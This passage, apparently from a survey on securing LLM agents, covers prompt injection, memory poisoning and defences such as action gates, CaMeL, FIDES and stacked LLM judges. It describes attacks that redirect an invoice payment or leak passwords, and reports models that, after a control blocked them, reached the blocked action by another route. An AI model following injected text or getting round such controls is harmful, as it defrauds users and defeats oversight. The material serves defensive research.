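An attacker can also misuse genuine entries without changing them. Fei and colleagues protect the user's messages with authentication tags, which only someone with a secret key can create. But a replayed message still has a valid tag, and deleting a cancellation leaves the tags on the other messages valid, so their gate also checks that the messages are in order and that none is missing. If any check fails, the gate allows no actions, so an attacker can stop the agent from working but cannot choose what it is allowed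 to do. The gate withstood all eight adaptive attacks the team tried.

### Misleading advice with no tool call

An agent can cause harm just by answering a question. If someone plants a note that misstates a contract's 90-day notice period as 30 days, the agent may repeat the error to the user, who then misses the deadline. The agent has proposed no tool call, so an action gate has nothing to check.

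Karunanidhi's test of false memories was of this kind. In the undefended system, a false entry ranked first for every question, and false entries made up a fifth of the retrieved text. The agent's accuracy fell sharply, but it took no unauthorised action. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* explicitly excludes biased answers that lead to no consequential action, so its guarantee would hold even if the agent misled its user.

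The same weakness appears in documents that agents write. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that attempts to plant false facts in compliance documents succeeded almost every time on most models and nearly half the time on the most resistant, Claude Sonnet. It recommends cross-checking several sources. A gate helps little even if the agent uses a tool to send such a document. In the main tests by Ameur and colleagues, none of the 134 attacks that changed an argument such as a recipient or file path succeeded, but 24 of the 32 attacks on the content of messages, events and files did.

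### Measuring which layer stopped an attack

An attack success rate does not show whether the model refused an attack or a gate blocked it. To distinguish the two, Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, recorded everything that passed between the agent's software and its model. In the main experiment, another agent sent the target a seemingly legitimate task, which involved installing a program that gave the attacker access to files. Han tested three versions of the attack on three agents (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code), each with five models, and ran each combination 20 times, for 900 runs in total.

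| Outcome | Deciding layer | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the model refused or did only the harmless part | Model | 451 | 50.1% |
| B: the model began the attack and stopped by itself | Model | 124 | 13.8% |
| C: the model complied, but the agent's controls blocked the action | Agent's controls | 82 | 9.1% |
| D: the attack succeeded | Neither | 243 | 27.0% |

A language model classified the outcome of each run twice, and people decided the 94 runs where its answers differed or were inconclusive. The shares don't estimate how often such attacks would succeed in practice, because Han designed the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes and used five commercial models from China.

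The agent's controls stopped about one in four of the 325 runs in classes C and D, where the model complied fully. Han found that after a block the model often tried another route. For example, when Hermes refused to write a file with one tool, the model wrote it through the terminal. A run that ended this way counts as a success for the attacker, even though a control blocked the first attempt.

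The next table separates outright refusals from what happened afterwards. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Agent | Model refused (A) | Attack succeeded (D) | Success when the model did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 69% | 12% | 39% |
| OpenClaw | 35% | 24% | 37% |
| Claude Code | 46% | 45% | 83% |

Hermes did better than OpenClaw because its models refused more often, while OpenClaw did better than Claude Code because of what happened after the model failed to refuse. The overall success rates do not show this difference.

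### Trials with warning labels

Han noticed that Hermes adds a warning to messages from other agents, telling the model to treat them as untrusted and not to follow instructions in them. OpenClaw adds only the message's source, and Claude Code adds nothing. Han ran three trials on Hermes, with 20 runs per condition, to test whether the warning explained the refusals.

- With the original warning on messages, no attacks succeeded. With a neutral label in its place, 60% did.
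- With a malicious tool already installed, 95% of attacks succeeded. After Han labelled the tool as unaudited, none did.
- With a memory of an earlier successful attack in the store, 35% succeeded. After Han labelled the memory as unverified, none did.

The differences are large, but Han chose one attack and one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because they had shown the greatest contrast between Hermes and the other agents. Other combinations would probably show a smaller effect. No successes in 20 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%. The neutral label described the message as routine, so that trial compared a warning with a mild reassurance rather than with no label. Every run included an attack, so the trials don't show whether the labels would make the model refuse harmless tools or ignore useful memories.

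Like other marks on untrusted text, these labels work only if the model recognises the attack and refuses. In the invoice case, an "unverified" label might make the model ask about the new account, but if the model didn't ask, the gate would still allow the payment.

### Whether compliance and interception are independent

With OpenClaw and the model Kimi K2.7 Code, one version of the attack got past the model's refusal in all 20 runs but never succeeded. Han explains that the model complied and OpenClaw's controls blocked the action. The published rates alone don't confirm this for every run, because the runs counted as getting past refusal include class B, where the model stopped by itself. The same attack with the same model succeeded in 35% of runs on Hermes and 100% on Claude Code, so the choice of agent mattered.

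From this case, Han concludes that the model's compliance and the agent's execution are "two independent events". If that means the model can comply without the action taking effect, the 82 runs in class C are enough to show it. Statistical independence is a stronger claim, because it would require the agent's controls to be just as likely to fail on attacks that fool the model as on those that don't.

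Han did not measure the correlation between the layers, and the experiment could not have done so. When the model refuses, it proposes no harmful action, so the 451 runs in class A don't show whether the agent's controls would have worked. The layers also seem to affect each other. In some class C runs, a block led the model to recognise the attack and give up, while in other runs the model looked for a way around the block. How often the controls hold therefore depends partly on the model.

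A direct test would send the harmful tool calls straight to the agent's controls, including those the model refused to make. Comparing the controls' results with the model's refusals for each attack would show whether the two layers tend to fail on the same attacks.

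## Designs that carry trust labels from content to action

When the invoice agent paid the criminal, the gate checked the account number against the agent's own note and found a match, but nothing linked the note to the email of 2 March. With information-flow control, the runtime keeps that link by labelling data on arrival, carrying the label along when the agent summarises, stores or combines the data, and checking the label before a tool runs. Content-integrity and execution-time controls therefore use the same labels.

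### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control comes from 1970s research on computer systems. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents using two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) or untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$), and a confidentiality label marks it as public ($\mathbf{L}$, for low) or secret ($\mathbf{H}$, for high). A stranger's job application, for example, is untrusted and secret.

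When the agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. This operation is called a join and has the symbol $\sqcup$:

$$\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}, \qquad \mathbf{L} \sqcup \mathbf{H} = \mathbf{H}.$$

A summary of nine trusted documents and one untrusted document counts as untrusted, because nobody can reliably tell which documents influenced the model's wording.

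Labels can also be lists of people. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. An integrity label of this kind lists everyone who could have written the data. If the same people could also write those files, the summary's integrity label would name all four.

Policies then set which labels a tool accepts. Biba's principle, an old rule in computer security, forbids low-integrity data from influencing anything that requires high integrity. For an agent, this means that untrusted text must not cause a consequential action. If $\ell_f$ is the integrity label of the decision to call a tool and $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ are the labels of its arguments, the call may go ahead only if

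$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = \mathbf{T}.$$

The label $\ell_f$ matters because a model that has just read a hostile web page may choose the wrong tool, even if every argument comes from the user.

A separate confidentiality rule lets the agent send data only if everyone who can read the destination is allowed to read the data. This limits what an attacker can learn from the agent's action, but it doesn't prevent an injection from choosing that action.

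### The invoice payment with labels

Suppose the company labels its own instructions as trusted and all text in incoming email as untrusted, even when the email is from a known supplier. The Halden Paper case would then have the following labels.

| Date | Data | Derived from | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Email with the new account number | Outside sender | Untrusted |
| 2 March | The agent's updated note | The email | Untrusted |
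| 23 March | Standing instruction to pay invoices | The company | Trusted |
| 23 March | Invoice for 180 euros | Outside sender | Untrusted |
| 23 March | Proposed payment | The instruction, the invoice and the note | Untrusted |

The email and the note pass without warning, because storing untrusted data is allowed. On 23 March, just before the payment tool runs, the gate either stops the payment or sends it to a person for confirmation, even though 180 euros is below the limit for human approval. The request for confirmation can show that the account number came from the email of 2 March, which gives the person a reason to phone the supplier.

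This works only if the agent's memory keeps the label for three weeks. It also depends on how the company assigns labels. If the company had decided to trust authenticated email from known suppliers, every row in the table would be labelled trusted and the payment would go through, because the criminal wrote from the supplier's real mailbox.

The strict rule also blocks payment of every legitimate invoice, since the amount always comes from an outside sender. A more useful policy would require a trusted account number but accept an untrusted amount up to some limit. But if the agent reads the invoice before deciding to pay, untrusted text has already influenced the decision. The designs below are meant to prevent that influence while still using the data.

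### CaMeL: a plan written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) extends the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, one model plans and calls tools, and another, with no tools, reads untrusted text. This keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026).

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how it works. The planning model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For a request to pay Halden Paper's latest invoice, the program might look like this:

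```
invoice = newest_email(sender="Halden Paper")
amount  = ask_reader("What is the total in euros?", invoice)
account = read_note("Halden Paper", "account number")
pay(account, amount)
```

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. Nothing in the invoice can add a line to the program or change the order of the lines.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. It attaches tags called capabilities to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
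3. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns 180. The interpreter stores the number as a variable with its own capabilities.
4. Before calling `pay`, the interpreter passes the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities to a policy, which allows or denies the call.

An injection in the invoice could still make the quarantined model return the wrong amount. Separating the two models protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use, so CaMeL also needs capabilities. For the invoice, a policy could accept an amount from an email but require the account number to come from the company's own records.

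The policy can apply this requirement only if the note is still labelled with its source. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* points out that defences like CaMeL and FIDES work within one session and assume that nobody has tampered with the memory. If the store returned the account number as the company's own data, the policy would allow the payment.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python. Even in restricted form, features such as variables whose types can change and errors that change which code runs next make a program hard to analyse before running it. This weakens any guarantee about where data can flow.

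On AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced attack success to nearly zero while keeping high utility, as Li, Wen and colleagues note in *AgentDyn* (2026).

### FIDES: hiding data from the planner

CaMeL's planner has to plan every step in advance, whereas FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner choose one step at a time. The planner's context has a label, which is the join of the labels of everything in it. If a tool result would make that label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. It does this separately for each field, so the planner may see an email's date but not its body.

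A user might ask the agent to check the three latest emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event.

1. The planner calls the email tool. The context is trusted and the email bodies are untrusted, so FIDES hides the bodies in variables.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, whether the emails contain a meeting request. It restricts the answer to yes or no.
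3. The planner looks at the answer. This is the only untrusted information it sees.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants. These stay hidden in another variable.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with the variable's name. FIDES replaces the name with the stored values, checks the policy and runs the tool.

Reading the answer in step 3 would normally make the context untrusted, so FIDES also records what type of answer the quarantined model could give. A yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an injected instruction, so a policy may let it influence an action. A free-text answer could contain such an instruction, so the policy would block it.

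Costa and colleagues proved that label tracking can prevent secret data from flowing directly to public destinations. Label tracking does not prevent indirect leaks. For example, if the agent calls one tool when a secret value is high and another when it is low, someone who can observe the calls learns something about the value. Preventing such leaks would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent has read a secret.

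Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policy checks, none succeeded against either, after the team examined the remaining cases by hand and excluded those that AgentDojo had misjudged or that the policies allowed. These results depend partly on how the data was labelled. The team labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive in a field labelled trusted. A company labelling its own data would not know in advance which fields attackers would use.

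The table shows the share of tasks that the agents completed without an attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, policy checks reduced the ordinary agent's score from 84% to 42%. FIDES scored 50% under the same checks, so hiding the data recovered about a fifth of the loss. On travel tasks, the policies allowed many tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, and FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent because GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over an ordinary agent with policy checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

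Some of the failures are intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the behaviour that injections exploit. In another task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden, so GPT-4o judged one suspicious by its amount alone and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success, and the agent broke no rule, but it had decided without looking at relevant evidence.

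### Tasks that need a new plan

Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo overstates the performance of defences that depend on an initial plan. By their count, only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing a tool result. Costa and colleagues use a broader definition and classify over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks as dependent on what the agent reads, but only 5–10% of the other tasks.

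In AgentDyn, Li and colleagues' own benchmark, all 60 tasks require the agent to replan. The tasks involve shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday errands, and take about seven steps on average. Each includes a harmless third-party instruction that the agent has to follow, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. Combining the tasks with attacks gives 560 test cases.

CaMeL completed none of the tasks on any of the four main models, with or without an attack, and no attack succeeded. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of the attacks on it succeeded. Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's failure to complete tasks to its program being fixed before the agent encounters the page or message that shows what to do next. The lack of successful attacks is not evidence of security, since an agent that makes no progress on its tasks would have the same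 result.

The result shows only that CaMeL's design fails on tasks that an agent can't plan in advance, because Li and colleagues left out all other tasks. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, since agents that stopped to ask scored badly. A supervising user could write a new request after each surprise, and CaMeL could then plan again.

Systems that can revise their permissions did somewhat better. On GPT-4o, Progent completed 7% of the tasks and DRIFT 30%, and attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against both. DRIFT makes an initial plan but uses a language model to judge whether a departure from it is acceptable. Three of AgentDyn's six authors also helped develop DRIFT. AgentDyn did not test FIDES, whose planner can react to what it finds, so its performance on such tasks is unknown.

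### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains FIDES with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. Anyone can file a report, so the tool that fetches reports labels them untrusted. One report contains an injection telling the agent to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a public comment.

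By default, the framework hides the report in a variable so that the main model never sees it, and a quarantined model summarises it. If developers switch hiding off and rely on the policy checks alone, the injection may cause the main model to read the password file, which the policy allows. The file's contents are private, so reading them makes the whole context private. The framework then blocks the comment because the comment tool accepts only public data. A tool for changing files cannot run while untrusted text is in the context. Developers can have a person approve or reject calls that would otherwise be blocked.

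The announcement gives no test results, but it describes the framework's limitations. Developers have to label each data source themselves, and the framework treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the tool that reads bug reports, the integrity checks on later calls will pass. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer but more restrictive, and Microsoft asks developers whether they would accept that. The approval prompt shows only the blocked call and the reason, without the full history of the labels.

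### Keeping labels in memory

A note that an agent writes in one session can lose its trust label before the next. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) starts by signing every memory entry and keeping a log that reveals later changes. Signatures alone don't solve the problem, because the agent's own summary of a hostile email would also have a valid signature.

MemLineage therefore also links each new entry to the older entries the agent had retrieved when it wrote the new one. Each link has a weight that estimates how strongly the old entry influenced the new one. The estimate can come from a second language model or from the agent's own model, if its internal workings are accessible. An entry becomes untrusted if a chain of links, each with a weight above a threshold, leads back to an outside source. The agent may still read the entry, but a gate blocks sensitive actions that rely on it.

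The threshold is hard to choose because the estimates may become weaker as the agent summarises its own summaries. Ouyang and Hou model this with weights that start at 0.9 and shrink by 30% at each step, so that the weight of link $K$ is

$$w_K = 0.9 \times 0.7^{K-1}.$$

The fourth link has a weight of 0.31 and the fifth 0.22. With a threshold of 0.30, the fifth summary would not be labelled untrusted. They recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of five, but a lower threshold will also label more harmless memories as untrusted.

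In a simulation with scripted attacks and no real model, MemLineage stopped all three types of memory poisoning tested, while signatures alone stopped one. In a test with a real model, only one of six banking attacks from AgentDojo succeeded even without a defence. When the researchers deliberately made the agent vulnerable, all six succeeded without MemLineage and none succeeded with it. These tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but six attacks are too few to estimate how often it would fail, and nobody tuned them against MemLineage.

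Yedidel Louck's design in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* avoids estimating influence. The runtime labels each entry by the channel through which it arrived, such as the user's own messages or a web page, whatever the text claims about itself. Anything derived from untrusted content remains untrusted. This addresses three ways in which hostile content can come to look trustworthy:

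- The agent rewrites it in its own words.
- A trusted tool repeats it. In Louck's design, a tool's output is only as trusted as its least trusted input.
- Several planted entries agree with each other. Only independent trusted sources count as confirmation.

Before a consequential action, the gate checks whether the value that matters most, in this case the account number, came from any untrusted memories. If so, it allows the action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user has authorised that exact action. An authorisation covers one tool, one value and one amount, and works only once. On 23 March, the gate would block the payment because the account number came from the untrusted note and was neither confirmed nor authorised. If Halden Paper had really changed banks, the company could confirm the new number through, for example, an internal register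 and the bank.

Louck used a program to check the rule in every reachable state of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. The rule held in all 3,270 states. A further argument, partly by hand, extends the result to larger memories. In tests on eight language models, attacks that disguised their origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against earlier types of defence and never against Louck's. All legitimate tasks still succeeded, but the benchmark supplied the trusted confirmation they needed, which somebody has to obtain in practice.

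Louck's guarantees assume that the runtime assigns the correct labels, so a score of zero mostly confirms that the software follows its own rule. Louck also lists MemLineage among the designs defeated by disguised content, whereas Ouyang and Hou report that it stopped such attacks. They disagree because Louck assumes that summarising can remove the link between a summary and its source, while MemLineage tries to reconstruct that link, so the result depends on how good its estimates are.

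### Separate checks on permission and origin

Permission to use a tool does not determine which data the agent may put into it. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of maintenance instructions that tell an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a public internet record. The agent is allowed to read the file and update the record, but the value is a password, and copying it makes it public.

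AGATE uses fixed rules to check permission and origin separately. Permission must come from the operator's settings or from a real approval event in the software that runs the agent. A claim in a document that the user has approved something never counts as permission. Each approval applies to one session and one exact set of arguments, and by default it expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

To check origin, AGATE stores fingerprints of short passages that the agent has read, along with file names. When the agent is about to send data across a protected boundary, AGATE looks for matching passages in the call. Unlike FIDES, it doesn't assume that everything the model writes after reading a text depends on that text. But a change in wording can prevent a match.

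In one test, the agent had to clean up a mailbox. Its memory contained a planted false claim that the user had given standing approval for permanent deletions. AGATE blocked the agent's call because it contained text from a registered source. The model then rewrote the call's arguments and reached the deletion tool, which was simulated.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the operator's settings in twelve scenarios with business tools. When the settings broadly permitted 22 tools, the permission check refused 5 calls and the checks on data refused 23. When the settings permitted none, the permission check refused 11 and the checks on data refused 8. The two kinds of check evidently catch different calls, and the share each refuses depends on how much the operator has permitted. An agent can make several attempts at one attack, so the number of refused calls is not the number of attacks prevented.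 Nobody has yet run the same attacks with each check switched off in turn, which would show how much each contributes.

AGATE refused at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five of the eight refusals happened because the agent was legitimately reusing text it had read. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed as a result.

### When most of the agent's data become untrusted

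A join always takes the more restrictive label, so labels can only become stricter as an agent works. In Costa and colleagues' tests, this prevented the ordinary agent from completing nearly four fifths of the Slack tasks it could otherwise complete. The problem is worse for an agent with long-term memory, because an untrusted entry can also affect the labels of later sessions.

Hiding data slows the spread of labels but leaves the planner without information it may need. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed another method in 2024, which finds the part of the context that influenced the model's answer and has the model answer again from that part alone. The new answer needs only the labels of that part. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages instead of the whole run.

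The rules also take work to maintain. Qu and colleagues note that somebody has to write a policy for each new tool, which is impractical for an agent whose users install many third-party skills.

### Deciding when to raise trust

An agent that can never act on outside information can't do tasks such as paying an invoice, so every practical design has some way to raise the information's trust label, which security researchers call endorsement. PerMIT requires a person or a language model to confirm the exact value, and Louck's design requires two independent sources. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might also upgrade a document once an injection filter has passed it. The label would then be only as reliable as the filter, and they warn that relying on such filters can dilute the guarantee.

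FIDES's exception for short answers has a similar weakness. A yes or no cannot contain an instruction, but it can determine whether the agent acts. If the planner uses the quarantined model to check whether an invoice is genuine, one wrong answer is enough to make the agent pay a fraudulent one.

A trusted label, like a valid signature, does not mean the data is true. Jiang and colleagues state that trust in PerMIT refers to a value's origin and who authorised it, not its correctness.

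### Judgements that labels cannot check

Qu and colleagues set out four properties that an agent needs for its actions to match what the user wanted. Instruction integrity requires every action to trace back to an authenticated user, and data flow integrity requires data to go only where their source permits. Tool integrity requires tools to behave only as described. Judgment integrity requires that irrelevant text not change the agent's decisions.

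They then rated existing defences. "Full" in the table means the design provably enforces the property, and "partial" means it has a relevant mechanism that attackers could bypass. NemoClaw and IronClaw are protected versions of the OpenClaw agent.

| Defence | Main method | Instruction | Data flow | Judgment | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | Filters incoming text | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
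| CaMeL | Fixes the plan and labels data | Full | Full | None | None |
| NemoClaw | Runs the agent in a sandbox | None | None | None | Partial |
| IronClaw | Combines sandboxing, filters and policies | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

Qu and colleagues based the ratings on their own judgement of each design rather than on tests. CaMeL's full marks also depend on correct policies and labels. None of the eleven defences they rated fully covers all four properties. CaMeL relies on trustworthy tools, so it would not detect a payment tool that also copied the user's files to a stranger.

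The filter has a partial rating for judgment because it may remove text meant to sway the agent, whereas CaMeL leaves that text for the quarantined model to read. Suppose the company asks its agent to choose the best of three quotes for paper. The quarantined model has to read all three and returns one supplier's name. If boastful language in a quote tips the choice, the answer has the same untrusted label as it would after a fair comparison. A policy based on that label therefore can't block the distorted choice without also preventing the agent from comparing quotes at all.

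## Whether stacked layers fail independently

Qu and colleagues rated defences on four properties and found none that covers all four, so an operator has good reason to use several. The protection a second defence adds depends on whether it fails on the same cases as the first.

The usual way to estimate a stack's miss rate is to multiply the miss rates of its layers. If two layers miss attacks independently, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that both miss the same attack is $p_1 \times p_2$. Under this assumption, two layers that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 4%, and three would miss 0.8%.

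*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a five-layer defence for a language model by multiplying the layers' miss rates, but it warns that layers with the same blind spot fail together. For example, if neither the input filter nor the output filter can parse transliterated Telugu, an attack written that way passes both. Multiplying miss rates measured in English therefore does not give the joint miss rate in India.

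### Shared difficulty

Two layers can fail together even if they have no blind spot in common, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. In an invented example, half of all attacks are easy to catch and half are hard. Each of two layers misses 1% of the easy attacks and 39% of the hard ones, so each misses 20% overall. Within each half, the layers miss independently. The share of attacks that both miss is

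$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.01 \times 0.01) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.39 \times 0.39) = 0.076,$$

or 7.6%, nearly twice the 4% that multiplication predicts. An attack that has got past the first layer is almost certainly a hard one, so the second layer misses 38% of these attacks instead of 20%.

More generally, let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the chances that each layer misses a given attack. These chances vary from attack to attack. If the layers miss independently once the attack is fixed, then

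$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

The covariance is positive when the same attacks are hard for both layers to catch, and negative when each layer is strong where the other is weak. If the second layer in the example missed 39% of the attacks that were easy for the first to catch and 1% of those that were hard, both layers would miss only 0.4% of all attacks. Multiplying the layers' miss rates can therefore overestimate the combined miss rate as well as underestimate it.

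Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed a theory of this kind for software, using a function they called the intensity of coincident errors. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, their key idea was that the demands on a program vary in difficulty.

### Earlier tests on programs and antivirus software

Eckhardt and Lee wrote about N-version programming, in which $N$ separate teams write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on each input, and a vote decides the output. If the versions failed independently, the system's failure rate would fall roughly as the $N$th power of one version's failure rate. Engineers had already used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310.

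*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran it on one million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. However, two or more versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed at once. The students had worked separately, but they gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

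Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, quotes the Knight and Leveson experiment's conclusion that the data reject the independence model at the 99% confidence level for this particular problem. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment shows that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures, but it used only one problem and one group of students, so it can't show how strongly failures would be correlated in other programs.

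Antivirus programs are closer to agent defences, because they also have to recognise hostile input. *Diversity for Security*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes an analysis of 1,599 malware samples that decoy computers collected over 178 days. The team submitted the samples to 32 antivirus products and found that using more than one significantly improved detection. Such gains don't require independence. In the invented example, the second layer reduces misses from 20% to 7.6%, which is still worthwhile, although independent layers would have reduced them to 4%. A related paper by the same team, *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, notes that empirical evidence on the effectiveness of diversity is rare.

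### Rules and judges on the same actions

The most direct evidence on gates for agent actions comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026). Yang assembled 1,119 labelled actions, of which a gate should block 560, warn about 180 and allow 379. Yang counts misses only among the 560 harmful actions.

Five gates judged every action:

- The rule layer has 174 regular expressions (patterns that match text) from AgentTrust, a runtime that Yang developed.
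- The four LLM judges are GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

Each gate could allow the proposed action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. The gates received the action but not the emails or web pages that had led to it. Yang also removed the human-written descriptions from the judges' input, since these often named the threat. When another judge, from DeepSeek, received the descriptions for one set of actions, its misses on that set fell from five to none.

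The table compares two pairs of gates, counting an escalation to a person as a catch.

| Pair | Misses of each alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

Opus alone missed 59 harmful actions. Adding Haiku reduced that to 29, about half. Adding the rules instead reduced it to seven, although the rules alone missed more than Haiku alone.

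The other pairs show the same pattern. Yang computed the correlation between each pair's misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both gates miss exactly the same actions. The median was 0.34 for the six pairs of judges and 0.002 for the four pairs that combined the rules with a judge. Only the six correlations between judges were statistically significant.

### Counting equivalent layers

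Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. If $n$ independent layers each miss at rate $g$, their joint miss rate is $g^n$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g},$$

where $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the observed joint miss rate and $g$ is the geometric mean of the single miss rates. For two layers, $g = \sqrt{p_1 p_2}$. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of 560 actions and jointly missed 29, so

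$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln(29/560)}{\ln(59/560)} = 1.32.$$

The two judges are therefore worth about one and a third independent layers. The rules missed 75 actions, so for the rules and Opus

$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln(7/560)}{\ln(\sqrt{75 \times 59}/560)} = 2.06.$$

A value above 2 means that the pair missed fewer actions together than expected if they failed independently. Here they missed seven together and about eight were expected, a difference too small to be meaningful. The 95% intervals are 1.16–1.49 for the judges and 1.72–2.48 for the rules and Opus.

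The lowest possible score, or floor, is not always 1. If one layer's misses all fall among the other's, the joint miss rate equals the rate of the better layer. For Haiku and Opus, which have the same miss rate, the floor is exactly 1. If the rates differ, the better layer's rate is lower than the geometric mean, so the score exceeds 1 even though the weaker layer has added nothing. The floor for the rules and Opus is

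$$\frac{\ln(59/560)}{\ln(\sqrt{75 \times 59}/560)} = 1.06.$$

The floor matters most when the miss rates are far apart. Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of harmful actions. Pairing it with judges gave scores of 1.91–1.97, which make the layers look almost independent, but the floors for those pairs were 1.83–1.88.

The next table gives the number of harmful actions that every gate in a stack missed, followed by the equivalent layers, with the floor in brackets.

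| Stack | Joint misses, escalation counts as a catch | Equivalent layers | Joint misses, escalation counts as a miss | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Opus | 29 | 1.32 (1.00) | 35 | 1.32 (1.05) |
| Opus, Sonnet | 49 | 1.21 (1.12) | 53 | 1.22 (1.15) |
| GPT-5.5, Opus | 6 | 1.40 (1.31) | 27 | 1.34 (1.02) |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 (1.61) | 19 | 1.65 (1.13) |
| Rules, GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.80 (1.36) | 10 | 1.88 (1.08) |
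| Rules, Haiku | 9 | 1.94 (1.06) | 14 | 1.86 (1.01) |
| Rules, Opus | 7 | 2.06 (1.06) | 7 | 2.09 (1.06) |
| Rules, Sonnet | 10 | 2.13 (1.06) | 14 | 2.03 (1.09) |
| Rules, all four judges | 2 | 2.25 (1.69) | 2 | 2.77 (1.14) |

If an escalation counts as a miss, the rules combined with any single judge did better than all four judges together. Scores based on five or fewer joint misses are very uncertain, including those for the full stack of five gates.

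### Judges from different companies

In Yang's test, pairing judges from different companies gave about as much independence as pairing two Claude models. The DeepSeek judge, which judged two of the three collections of actions, scored between 1.26 and 1.43 when paired with each of the other four judges. Paired with the rules, it scored 1.83 or 1.84, depending on how escalations are counted.

Other research on language models supports the same conclusion. Yang cites a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, which found that when models from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer in most cases. Goel and colleagues found that models that share more errors are worse at overseeing each other. Both results suggest that adding a different kind of check helps more than adding a model from another vendor, although neither is specific to agent actions.

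The reason the judges fail together is less clear. Yang used the other gates' mistakes to identify hard actions, and estimated that shared difficulty could explain 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on which gates were used and how escalations were counted. Disguised commands, such as encoded ones, defeated two judges at once less often than other harmful actions did, so they do not explain the overlap.

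### What one more layer adds

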